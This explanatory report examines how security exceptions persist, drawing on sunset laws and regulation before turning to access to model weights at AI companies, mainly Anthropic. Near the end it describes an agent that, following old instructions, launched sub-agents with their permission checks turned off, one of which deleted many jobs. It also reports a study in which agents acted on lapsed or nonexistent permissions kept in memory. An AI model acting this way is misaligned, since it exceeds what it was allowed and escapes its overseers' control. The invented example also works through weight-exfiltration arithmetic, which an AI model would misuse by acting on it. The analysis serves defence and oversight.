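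The same idea is now common under the name just-in-time access, mostly for administrators' rights. Someone repairing a database requests the necessary rights, gets them for perhaps two hours, and then loses them automatically. The finance team's password-only login could work the same way. If the team needs the tool for four hours a month, the weak login could be off more than 99% of the time. The risk would fall by less than that, because an intruder who controls an employee's computer can wait until the login is on or request access in the employee's name.

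No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare just-in-time access with ordinary exceptions. The argument for just-in-time access is strong where the problem is lapsed exceptions, but it depends on someone reading the requests. A company can check this in its own logs. Approvers who grant 99% of requests, most within ten seconds, are probably not reading them.

Automatic expiry can also stop a system that people still need. If the payroll team has an overnight job that relies on the finance tool's exception, payroll may fail on the night the exception ends. Engineers could check for this two weeks earlier by switching the exception off for an hour on a weekday morning, when they are there to switch it back on. This test is easy and worth doing, but it would miss a job that runs only at night or once a quarter. One bad failure might lead managers to abandon automatic expiry, much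 as Microsoft stopped replacing its signing keys after an outage.

### Deadlines set from outside

An organization can usually move or ignore a deadline it sets for itself, as the IRS could with its one-year limit, but a customer's deadline is harder to escape. The 180-day limit on conditional status under CMMC, the program for US defense contractors, is now in the Defense Department's contracting regulations as well as the program's own rule (Federal Register, 2025).

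The program also limits how much a contractor can leave unfinished. The Net Effect's *Understanding POAMs in CMMC 2.0* puts the maximum at 22 open requirements at Level 2. This is because a contractor can lose at most 22 points, and the maximum falls to 20 if one of the gaps is the three-point encryption requirement. At Level 3, a contractor must meet 80% of the requirements and can't postpone any of seven specified ones, including a security operations center and an incident response team, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations.

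A contractor that misses the deadline can lose business, which is a stronger incentive than a reminder from the security office. But there seem to be no published figures on what share of contractors close their gaps in time. A conditional status granted on 10 November 2025, when the program's first phase began, would have run out in May 2026, so the department should be able to calculate that share for the first group.

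Such a result is harder to trust now that the program's second phase is suspended, because many contractors judge for themselves whether they have closed their gaps. Pivot Point Security, a consultancy, writes that the department has directed officials not to grant any CMMC waivers during the suspension. It adds that a waiver removes only the need for an assessment, and that the contractor must still meet the security requirements. A contractor can still avoid the 180-day deadline by classifying a gap as a temporary deficiency or an enduring exception.

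In November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which created a list of flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and generally gave civilian federal agencies two weeks to fix the newer ones. CISA typically told agencies to stop using a product if no fix or mitigation was available. That default is stricter than a risk acceptance, which lets a team that can't comply keep using the product once someone signs off.

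But agencies may not have enough staff to meet a deadline. The short-staffed IRS, for example, has missed its own deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers were already exploiting. One agency's record isn't enough to judge how well CISA's directive works across the government.

### How often temporary laws end

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Legislatures have used end dates for much longer than security offices have, and researchers have counted some of the results. Sunset clauses are a useful comparison for security exceptions, although laws, unlike firewall rules, have public debate and organized supporters.

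*New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) reports that temporary laws in Israel's parliament, the Knesset, rose from 3.49% of all new laws in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth. Most of the temporary laws in the study had expired, contrary to a common assumption among scholars.

Sunset clauses often fail to limit how long emergency measures last, according to the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022). Kotler Hadari (2020), in *The political turmoil*, describes a state of emergency that Israel's government declared in 1948 and the Knesset has extended every year since. A temporary rule letting security guards take their guns home had lasted five years, at the sole discretion of one minister, and critics said nobody had collected data on its effects.

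These accounts can all be true. A temporary law that expires on time after 18 months gets little attention, while one that lasts for decades gives journalists a story at every renewal. The same bias makes old exceptions dominate a register.

*Mut zum Gesetz auf Zeit* ("Courage for laws with an end date") (Hoffmann and Kullas, 2026) compares end dates and compulsory reviews in several countries. Its publisher, a German foundation for family businesses, wants less bureaucracy. A bill in the German state of Hesse, *Gesetz zur Verlängerung der Geltungsdauer und Änderung befristeter Rechtsvorschriften* (Hessischer Landtag, 2025), gives more detail on individual renewals.

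| Place | What came up for expiry or review | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Temporary laws | Most expired | Bar-Siman-Tov |
| Hesse, 2025 | 17 laws due to expire | Government planned to renew 10 with little or no change, renew 6 with changes, and let 1 expire | Hessischer Landtag |
| Australia, since 2003 | Regulations and similar instruments | 20% expired, 17% repealed without replacement, 23% replaced | Hoffmann and Kullas |
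| South Korea | Administrative rules, most with a review date but no expiry | About 20% of reviewed rules abolished or relaxed | Hoffmann and Kullas |

Much of the variation probably reflects the purpose of the end date. Hesse normally gives even ordinary laws an end date, usually after seven years, to make officials review them, and expects to keep most of them. Israel's temporary laws are supposed to meet a temporary need. An exception that covers the wait for a vendor's update is more like the Israeli laws, so a 90% renewal rate for such exceptions would be alarming. That rate would be quite reasonable for exceptions more like Hesse's laws, such as one for a test bench that must match an old military radio.

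Hoffmann and Kullas add up the Australian figures and report that about 60% of the instruments were repealed or replaced, but a replacement can be nearly identical to the original. At most 37% disappeared altogether.

### Whether reviews change anything

Hesse's bundle of ten renewals seems to have been approved without being read. The Hessischer Landtag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht* (2025) records that the legal affairs committee took up the bill on 24 June 2025, the day parliament referred it, and recommended passing it unchanged. A 2023 bundle also extended seven laws with little or no change.

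But the ministries had done most of the reviewing beforehand. For the state's insolvency law, they consulted courts, bar associations, local governments, churches and others, and rejected the few changes suggested. When they reviewed another law, they found that federal reforms had left two sections without effect, and the bill deletes those sections. A count of renewals alone would not show such deletions, so a security office should record whether a renewed exception covers fewer systems than before, as well as whether it continues.

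According to Hoffmann and Kullas, Virginia's state agencies had to review their regulations every four years, but nobody enforced this, so many agencies skipped the review or filled in a checklist confirming that they still needed every rule. In 2022 the governor created an office to supervise the reviews and set a target of cutting requirements by 25%. By the end of his term, agencies had removed or eased 35.7% of them, according to his final report. The supervision probably helped, but the target, set at the same time, may have too, and the 35.7% figure comes from the governor who set that target.

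Idaho had a more drastic review by accident. In 2019 its legislators quarreled and failed to pass the yearly bill that kept the state's administrative rules in force, so the whole code expired. The governor used the lapse to have it rewritten, and someone had to make a case for each rule that came back. The code has since shrunk by 38%, from 8,553 pages to 5,318. A security team that ended every exception at once would cause chaos, but it could try ending them one department at a time.

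Reviews may also achieve less over time. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarizes Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt's study of US states that made their agencies or regulations expire unless renewed. Adopting such a law was associated with a 27% rise in economic output per person within ten years. That is far too large to be the effect of sunset laws alone, and the estimate shrinks when the researchers exclude poorly matched states. Their finding that the gains taper off after about five years is more plausible. They suggest that early reviews clear a backlog, after which agencies learn to survive them. Part of the decline would happen anyway, because the first reviews remove the weakest programs and leave less for later reviews to remove.

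### When the expiry rule gets its own exceptions

Australian regulations expire on the first 1 April or 1 October on or after their tenth anniversary, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Sunsetting of legislative instruments* (2025). An agency can remake the regulation, repeal it or ask for a deferral. The government reminds agencies 18 months in advance, whereas a team might get 30 days' notice before a security exception ends.

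Even so, the largest regulations have avoided expiry. Stephen Argument, a legal adviser to parliamentary committees, describes in *Is 'Sunsetting' Limping Off into the Sunset?* how the government exempted the country's Migration Regulations in 2016. They were due to expire in October 2018, and an official review of the expiry system was still unfinished when a Senate committee questioned the exemption. The minister said that remaking the regulations would be expensive and would create uncertainty for millions of visa holders. Argument replies that if officials kept them as up to date as the minister claimed, remaking them shouldn't take much work.

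The minister had a point, because replacing a whole text can be very disruptive even when amending a few provisions at a time is easy. But the government could have kept a serious check without an expiry date. Instead, it chose a review every ten years, run by the department itself, with no duty to publish the result or act on it. Meanwhile, one list of exempt classes of regulation had grown from six to 58. A company that introduces automatic expiry should expect similar requests, probably from the teams with the oldest and most complicated systems, where a review could do the most good.

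### Why an existing exception is easier to approve

*The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) tested how people judge renewals. The researchers asked 1,206 Israelis whether the security service should be allowed to use physical means when interrogating terrorism suspects. Some read that this would be a new policy, and others that it had already been in effect for six months to five years. Of those who thought it was new, 59.2% approved, compared with 74.8% of those who thought it already existed.

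How long the policy had existed made no significant difference to approval, which was 72.8% after six months and 75.8% after five years. Nearly all of the increase was already there at six months, whereas approval should have kept rising if each uneventful year made a measure seem safer. Motsenok and colleagues attribute the increase to a preference for the way things already are. They also acknowledge that participants may have assumed the policy had worked because someone was proposing to extend it.

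As an illustration, if reviewers renewed exceptions at these rates every year, the earlier formula implies that the average exception would last about four years at 74.8% and two and a half years at 59.2%. The participants were members of the public making a single decision about interrogation, so the gap for security officials could be larger or smaller. The difference is still a good reason to try hiding from reviewers which requests are renewals.

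The periods offered on a form may also affect how long exceptions last. In another experiment, 395 people could reject the policy, approve it permanently or choose one of three temporary periods. When the shortest period was six months, 12.6% chose one year, compared with 32.5% when one year was the shortest. Many people seem to have wanted the shortest option, whatever its length. A security office whose form starts at 30 days may therefore grant shorter exceptions than one whose form starts at a year, and the only drawback would be more frequent renewals.

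An end date can also persuade people to accept an exception they would otherwise refuse. About 11% of those who rejected the policy in the first experiment agreed to it when the researchers offered a shorter period. Kotler Hadari quotes Bar-Siman-Tov as saying that some Knesset members openly supported temporary laws they would have opposed as permanent ones. End dates could therefore lead to more exceptions being granted, while people's preference for existing arrangements makes each one easier to renew.

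### Making each renewal harder

Motsenok and colleagues suggest requiring a larger majority to extend a temporary measure than to pass it, but they did not test this. A company could similarly require a more senior approver, or an additional one, at each renewal.

At a steady 90% renewal rate, the average exception lasts ten years, but if the rate falls by ten percentage points at each later review, the average drops to under four. Adding a second approver could cut the average from ten years to about five if each person independently approves 90% of renewals, because both would then approve only 81%. If the second person signs whatever the first has signed, the average stays at ten years. Senior approvers don't necessarily read carefully either, as NASA's top-level flight reviews showed with their two pages and ten minutes.

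The obvious way around such a system is to let the old exception end and file a new one. A finance team facing its third renewal might request "access for regulatory reporting" under a new number, and the count would start again. The register should therefore record how long each system has gone without a given control, regardless of how many requests have covered the gap.

Making renewals harder also burdens people whose exceptions should last. The owner of the military test bench would have to persuade increasingly senior people of the same facts. It would make more sense to recognize that exception as lasting and review it when the radio or the surrounding network changes.

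### Caps and charges

A cap forces teams to choose among their exceptions. According to Hoffmann and Kullas, South Korea capped regulations in 1998 by letting officials add a rule only if they removed another. The government also required agencies to register every regulation and automatically abolished unregistered ones. Under a similar rule for security, any exception missing from the register would stop working. This would be harsh, but it would give teams a strong reason to report their exceptions.

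Caps are easy to meet without achieving their purpose. Idaho counts the words and pages in its rules, which is a poor measure of how much work the rules cause. A department limited to ten exceptions could merge five narrow ones into one broad one and end up less secure. Giving riskier exceptions more points, as CMMC does with unmet requirements, would reduce this problem, but people would then argue over the score of every request. None of these examples shows how a cap affects security exceptions inside a company.

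Charging the requesting team would address a different problem, which is that the team benefits from the exception while others bear the risk. Suppose someone spends two hours a week, at $75 an hour, checking the finance tool's login records. That costs $7,800 a year. Adding the earlier estimate of $5,000 for expected losses brings the annual charge to $12,800. Over ten years, the department would pay $128,000, much less than the $300,000 cost of a replacement, so it would rightly keep the tool. If the chance of a break-in were 10% instead of 1%, the annual charge would be $57,800, and a replacement would pay for itself in just over five years.

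Someone outside the department has to estimate the risk, because a low estimate would reduce the department's charge. A rich department might also keep paying the charge and never comply. Charging for security exceptions is a reasonable idea from economics, but there seems to be no published test of it.

Some staff would stop requesting exceptions if they faced a charge, a cap or a harder renewal. If they had a 5% chance of getting caught using the tool secretly, the penalty would have to exceed $256,000 to outweigh a $12,800 charge. The register would then shrink, and the security office might see this as success, although the same weak logins were still in use. Any organization that tries these methods should scan its systems before and after, because nobody can tell from the register alone whether an exception ended or went unreported.

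### Changing the rule

Germany's information security office suggests changing a rule, rather than granting exceptions, when many departments need the same exception for the same reason. The advice is sensible, but the office gives no evidence of how much it improves security.

Hesse is a partial parallel: six of its 17 expiring laws were due for renewal with changes, which suggests that a fixed date can prompt officials to repair a rule as well as extend it. A new security rule could likewise do more than permit what everyone was already doing. It could set a lasting requirement for the unusual systems, such as keeping them on a separate network, and withdraw the old exceptions on the same day. The security office would then check forty machines against one clear rule instead of reading forty explanations.

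### A temporary service that the Pentagon shut down

In March 2020, as the pandemic sent its staff home, the US Defense Department set up Commercial Virtual Remote, a temporary collaboration service that ran on Microsoft Teams. The department had approved it for less sensitive information than its permanent systems could handle. More than a million people came to use it, so it could easily have become permanent.

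The department shut it down in June 2021. By then the department had a permanent Microsoft 365 service with stronger security, so staff could still hold the same kinds of meetings and share files in much the same way. One central office could also switch off the old service for everybody, without waiting for thousands of teams to decide they were ready.

The Pentagon's temporary service probably ended more because it had a replacement than because it had an end date. Microsoft's pause in replacing its consumer signing keys, by contrast, continued while the planned automation remained unfinished. The one law that Hesse planned to let expire in 2025 was, like the Pentagon's service, no longer needed, because federal law had changed. For the finance team, the most useful entry in the exception register may therefore be the name of the person responsible for getting the vendor's update installed.

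## Exceptions to model-weight access rules at AI companies

Giving people another way to do their work can end a security exception more reliably than setting an expiry date. AI companies have tried to do this for researchers who need a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, lists in its safety policy's version history an October 2024 plan to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights. Researchers would not need exceptions if these tools could do everything they want.

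New research often needs something existing tools can't do. Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes while it reads and writes. A tool can record those numbers and pass them on while the weights stay where they are. But a researcher with a new method may want to change a calculation halfway through, or retrain part of the model, before anyone has added that feature to the tool. Safety testers may want a copy of the model without its trained refusals, to see what it could do for someone who removed them.

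The security staff have good reasons to refuse exceptions. In its May 2025 report on the stricter ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, Anthropic explained that thieves could run a stolen model on their own machines, beyond the company's monitoring and safeguards. Each additional person with access also gives attackers one more account to take over. A company can't take back a copied model the way it can switch off a password-only login after a break-in.

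### What the published rules require

Much of the current thinking on access to model weights goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. It described five security levels, the highest of which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. RAND urged companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access, and harden the software through which everyone else uses the model.

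In June 2024, OpenAI described how it controls access to model weights in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. Staff need approval from more than one person to access storage containing the weights, and their permission expires after a set period unless someone renews it.

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in 2024, included a security level at which people outside the core research team could not access a model's raw weights on their own authority, but Google could grant exceptions for business need. Almost any team with a deadline can claim a business need, so the effectiveness of such a rule depends heavily on who approves the exceptions. In 2025, the company replaced its own security levels with ones based on RAND's.

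Companies can use the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, companies should authorize only the people who need access to unreleased weights, and review those authorizations at least every six months. A company that departs from a listed security measure must use a substitute that achieves the same objective. As under the payment-card standard, an adequate substitute can stay in place indefinitely.

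The code also uses "risk acceptance" differently from this report. In its template for companies' safety frameworks, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, puts the "risk acceptance determination" under risk assessment and security measures under a separate heading. When a company accepts a model's overall risk, it is not approving anyone's exception to an access rule.

By May 2025, an Anthropic employee who needed access to model weights had to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expired automatically. This is ordinary access under the rule, though it looks a lot like an exception. An exception would let someone skip the second approval or keep access that never expires.

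Anthropic evidently had some exceptions, because its planned next steps included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and better tracking of whether staff resolved them on time. It had just introduced more than 100 new controls, so these exceptions may not have involved model weights. The company didn't publish how many there were, who had approved them or how long they could last.

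In the February 2026 edition of its Risk Report, a regular account of the dangers its models pose, Anthropic added that users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. This limits what a thief can do with stolen credentials, but it doesn't end an exception, since a researcher who has one could log in again every hour for a year.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, doesn't specify who approves individual access exceptions or how long they can last. It does require each Risk Report to cover noteworthy cases in which the company departed, even temporarily, from the protections it had described. The company decides which cases are noteworthy. It publishes a report only every three to six months, so a 30-day exception could begin and end between reports.

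Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports and must hear promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but the company can choose whether to tell the public.

### Scope, exceptions and rewritten rules

A company can loosen a security rule without granting an exception, either by leaving a group of people or attackers outside the rule's scope or by rewriting the rule. These changes may be reasonable, but they don't normally appear in an exception register.

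| Change | Effect | When it ends | Anthropic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group outside the rule's scope | The rule no longer requires protection against that group | When someone changes the scope | Employees who can request access to systems that process weights |
| Time-limited exception | One person or team may depart from a rule that still applies | On its end date, unless someone renews it | Possibly some of the exceptions it was reducing in 2025 |
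| Rewritten rule | Everyone follows the new version | When someone rewrites it again | Time between model evaluations extended from three months to six |

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. The new version of its policy extended the interval between evaluations to six months, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. An evaluation after five months, which would have needed an exception under the old rule, counts as on time under the new one.

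The February 2026 rewrite was much larger. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the old policy, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic now argues that the world could become less safe if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections. The person who led the rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

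Those may be good reasons to change a rule. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy, and the company publishes them, so outsiders learn more about these changes than about its exceptions. But a rewrite can also remove a requirement just as it becomes inconvenient. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, but argues that the bar for doing so should be much higher, especially when a pending event prompts the change.

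### Anthropic's May 2025 change

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders."

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request time-limited access to them. A basic insider has no such access and cannot request it. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because it refers to access rather than skill. A new researcher who can request access is a sophisticated insider, while an expert hacker in the sales department could be a basic one.

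The change let Anthropic meet its standard without showing that its controls would stop these people from stealing the weights. It didn't give them permission to skip the second approval. In the table's terms, the company rewrote a rule and so moved a group outside its scope. With no exception to record, there was no end date or required compensating control.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. The weapons threat that ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) than through theft. The company also said that relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights, so they didn't significantly affect the risk. Its other main concern was AI systems that speed up AI research, where it expected the danger to come from sabotage by the systems rather than from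 theft.

The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable if they are much easier than theft. The argument about the number of employees is weaker, because one thief could publish the weights for everyone. The ASL-3 report says that stolen weights would allow the kind of unrestricted access central to the company's threat model.

Anthropic called the revision minor, but its significance depends partly on how many people can request access, and the company hasn't published that number. The revision came about a week before Anthropic put the ASL-3 protections into effect, and critics objected that the company had weakened the standard at the last minute in order to meet it. The timing doesn't prove that motive, but it does mean that Anthropic never had to show it could meet the stricter version.

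People can easily confuse the scope of a security standard with exceptions to it, as happened in a later argument. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) pointed out that Claude runs in data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and argued that a corporate espionage team at one of those companies could probably extract the weights if an executive backed it. Anthropic's standard lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers it covers.

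Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company had made no exceptions to its ASL-3 requirements for those data centers. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, wrote that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope, as the May change made clear. Both statements can be true, because a company doesn't need an exception to leave itself exposed to an attacker the standard doesn't cover.

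Habryka estimated that this reading would make 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorized access to the weights. Habryka answered that the definition is broader and covers access to the systems that process weights. Karnofsky wasn't persuaded that his own reading was unusual, but he said he would push for clearer wording.

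A commenter in the same discussion checked how RAND's report uses the word "insider." The report makes reducing insider threats a key goal of its third security level and gives company employees as an example. RAND evidently thought companies should defend against their own employees at that level, whatever the answer about data-center staff.

The exclusion has lasted, but Anthropic's stated reason for it has changed. In May 2025, Anthropic said that its models didn't warrant protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, it said that stopping them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved." Both reasons may be true, but a careful reviewer would want a new risk assessment if the justification for an ordinary exception changed this way. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that sophisticated insiders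 were still outside the scope 15 months after the May 2025 change.

It is also less clear what would bring these insiders back into scope. In 2025, Anthropic said it would strengthen its protection against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels. It has since stopped listing the controls that future levels will need. It now recommends that the whole industry protect against malicious employees with the greatest access, but says it can't commit to doing so alone. Its own plan does include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior by insiders.

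### Thirty days for a research team

The following example is invented. An AI company requires researchers to use its models through a tool that never shows them the weights. An interpretability team of twelve has a method that changes a model's calculations midway, which the tool can't yet do. The company gives the team direct access for 30 days and records the exception like this:

| Field | Entry |
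|---|---|
| Normal rule | Researchers reach models only through the research tool |
| Permission | Direct access to the weights of one model, in one isolated environment |
| People | Twelve named members of the interpretability team |
| Reason | The tool can't change calculations midway |
| Owner | Head of the interpretability team |
| Approver | Head of security, who has no responsibility for research deadlines |
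| Period | 1 to 30 June |
| Ending event | The tool gains the missing feature, or 30 June arrives, whichever is first |
| Person responsible for the feature | A named engineer on the tools team |
| Closure | The system removes access, and security staff find and delete every working copy |

Before signing, the approver should ask whether all twelve people need access. If two of them can run the experiments for the other ten, an attacker has two useful accounts to target instead of twelve.

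The compensating controls include an environment with no internet connection. Each session needs a second person's approval and ends after eight hours. Someone outside the team reads the access logs every day. Results can leave only through one monitored channel with a daily size limit. Anthropic uses a similar limit on outgoing data because a large model's weights take up several terabytes, which makes them hard to steal unnoticed over a slow connection.

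Suppose the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and the daily export limit is 20 gigabytes per person. Twelve accounts working together could export 240 gigabytes a day and have a full copy in just over eight days. If the 20-gigabyte limit applies to the whole environment, a full copy takes 100 days. But a thief could shrink the copy to a quarter of its size by storing each number less precisely, though this would reduce the model's quality. Exporting the smaller copy would take 25 days, which is before the exception ends. Lowering the limit to 5 gigabytes a day for the whole environment would raise that to 100 days.

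The team may find the 5-gigabyte limit too low, since records of a model's internal activity can be very large. It would then ask for an exception to this compensating control. The approver should treat that request as a new decision about the whole arrangement, because the first approval relied on the limit.

The access ends automatically on 30 June, as in just-in-time systems, but the copies remain. The researchers may have made several altered versions of the model, which are nearly as valuable to a thief as the original and may have names that don't suggest they contain its weights. Security staff therefore have to search the storage before they close the entry.

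The exception could become permanent at several points. On 10 June, a second team starts using one of the altered models, so ending the exception would now interrupt two projects. On 18 June, the engineer who was adding the missing feature moves to a product launch. Nobody tells the approver about the move, although it matters more than anything the interpretability team does, because the exception was most likely to end when that feature was finished.

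On 29 June, the team asks for another 30 days because it has a conference deadline on 8 July. The approver could extend the exception only until 8 July and require a new engineer and delivery date for the feature. If the approver grants the full 30 days, the next renewal will be easier to justify, since nothing has gone wrong. In August, two new researchers join the team, and an administrator adds them to the access group without asking anyone.

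By October, everyone is tired of the monthly paperwork. A manager proposes adding the interpretability team to the short list of staff with permanent access, and the company agrees. The register now lists the exception as closed, which would look like an improvement to anyone counting only open exceptions, but fourteen people have access with no end date.

### Agents that act on old permissions

AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks, can hold permissions too. An agent that ran experiments for the invented team in June might have a note in its memory that it may open the weights, but this would no longer be true on 1 July.

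In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) gave AI models invented office histories in which managers granted, narrowed and withdrew permissions. One model kept a written memory of the permissions, and another used that memory to decide whether to carry out a request. The memories often included a permission that no longer applied or had never existed, and the second model then nearly always acted on it. When the researchers corrected the memory, the unauthorized actions almost disappeared.

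The tasks were artificial and covered purchasing, finance and cybersecurity rather than model weights, so the study doesn't show how often this happens inside an AI company. Rebuilding the memory from the full history helped, but it cost more and new errors could appear later. Some other safeguards blocked many legitimate requests. A company can avoid relying on the agent's memory for access to weights by having the storage system check the current register at every request. If the permission ended on 30 June, the system would refuse the agent on 1 July even if the agent's notes still listed the permission as valid.

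According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring the agents and found out only because of the deletion. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass.

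### What companies haven't published

No AI company appears to have published how many exceptions to its weight-access rules it has granted, how old they are or how often it renews them. Anthropic withheld part of its February description of the two-person rule, citing public safety. In August, it listed ten security controls and redacted caveats on six of them without saying which, according to ai.rud.is. Those caveats could describe exceptions, technical limits or something else.

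Slightly more is known about other controls. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its automated monitoring of Claude Code, its programming agent, covered more than 90% of employees. A fairly small minority had opted out, some because they worked with user data that the monitor couldn't yet handle privately. The disclosure didn't include how long this exemption had existed.

The best-documented exemption that lasted too long also came from Anthropic, though it applied to filters rather than model weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off the filters on the platforms where contractors rate and test models. The filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for roughly 50,000 people. The setting also switched off the record of what the filters would have caught,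 so the exemption, like an exclusion in a detection rule, hid the evidence that might have led someone to question it.

Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. It also said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed, and it raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low." The company deserves credit for publishing this, but its February report, though written in good faith, had missed an exemption that was already nine months old.

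Any more specific claim about weights is an inference from other fields. For example, automatic timeouts should make lapsed exceptions rarer at AI companies than in the IRS's records. Repeated renewals and permanent additions to the access list are probably the bigger danger, because a timeout prevents neither. The figures for detection rules, embassies and temporary laws come from very different settings, so they can't be used to estimate what share of weight-access exceptions persist.

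Anthropic's policy allows outside reviewers to see nearly unredacted Risk Reports, and the trust that helps oversee the company can request such a review. The trust had not requested one for the August report. A reviewer could publish the number of open exceptions to weight-access rules, their median age and the share renewed more than once. These figures would not reveal to an attacker which control was weak.
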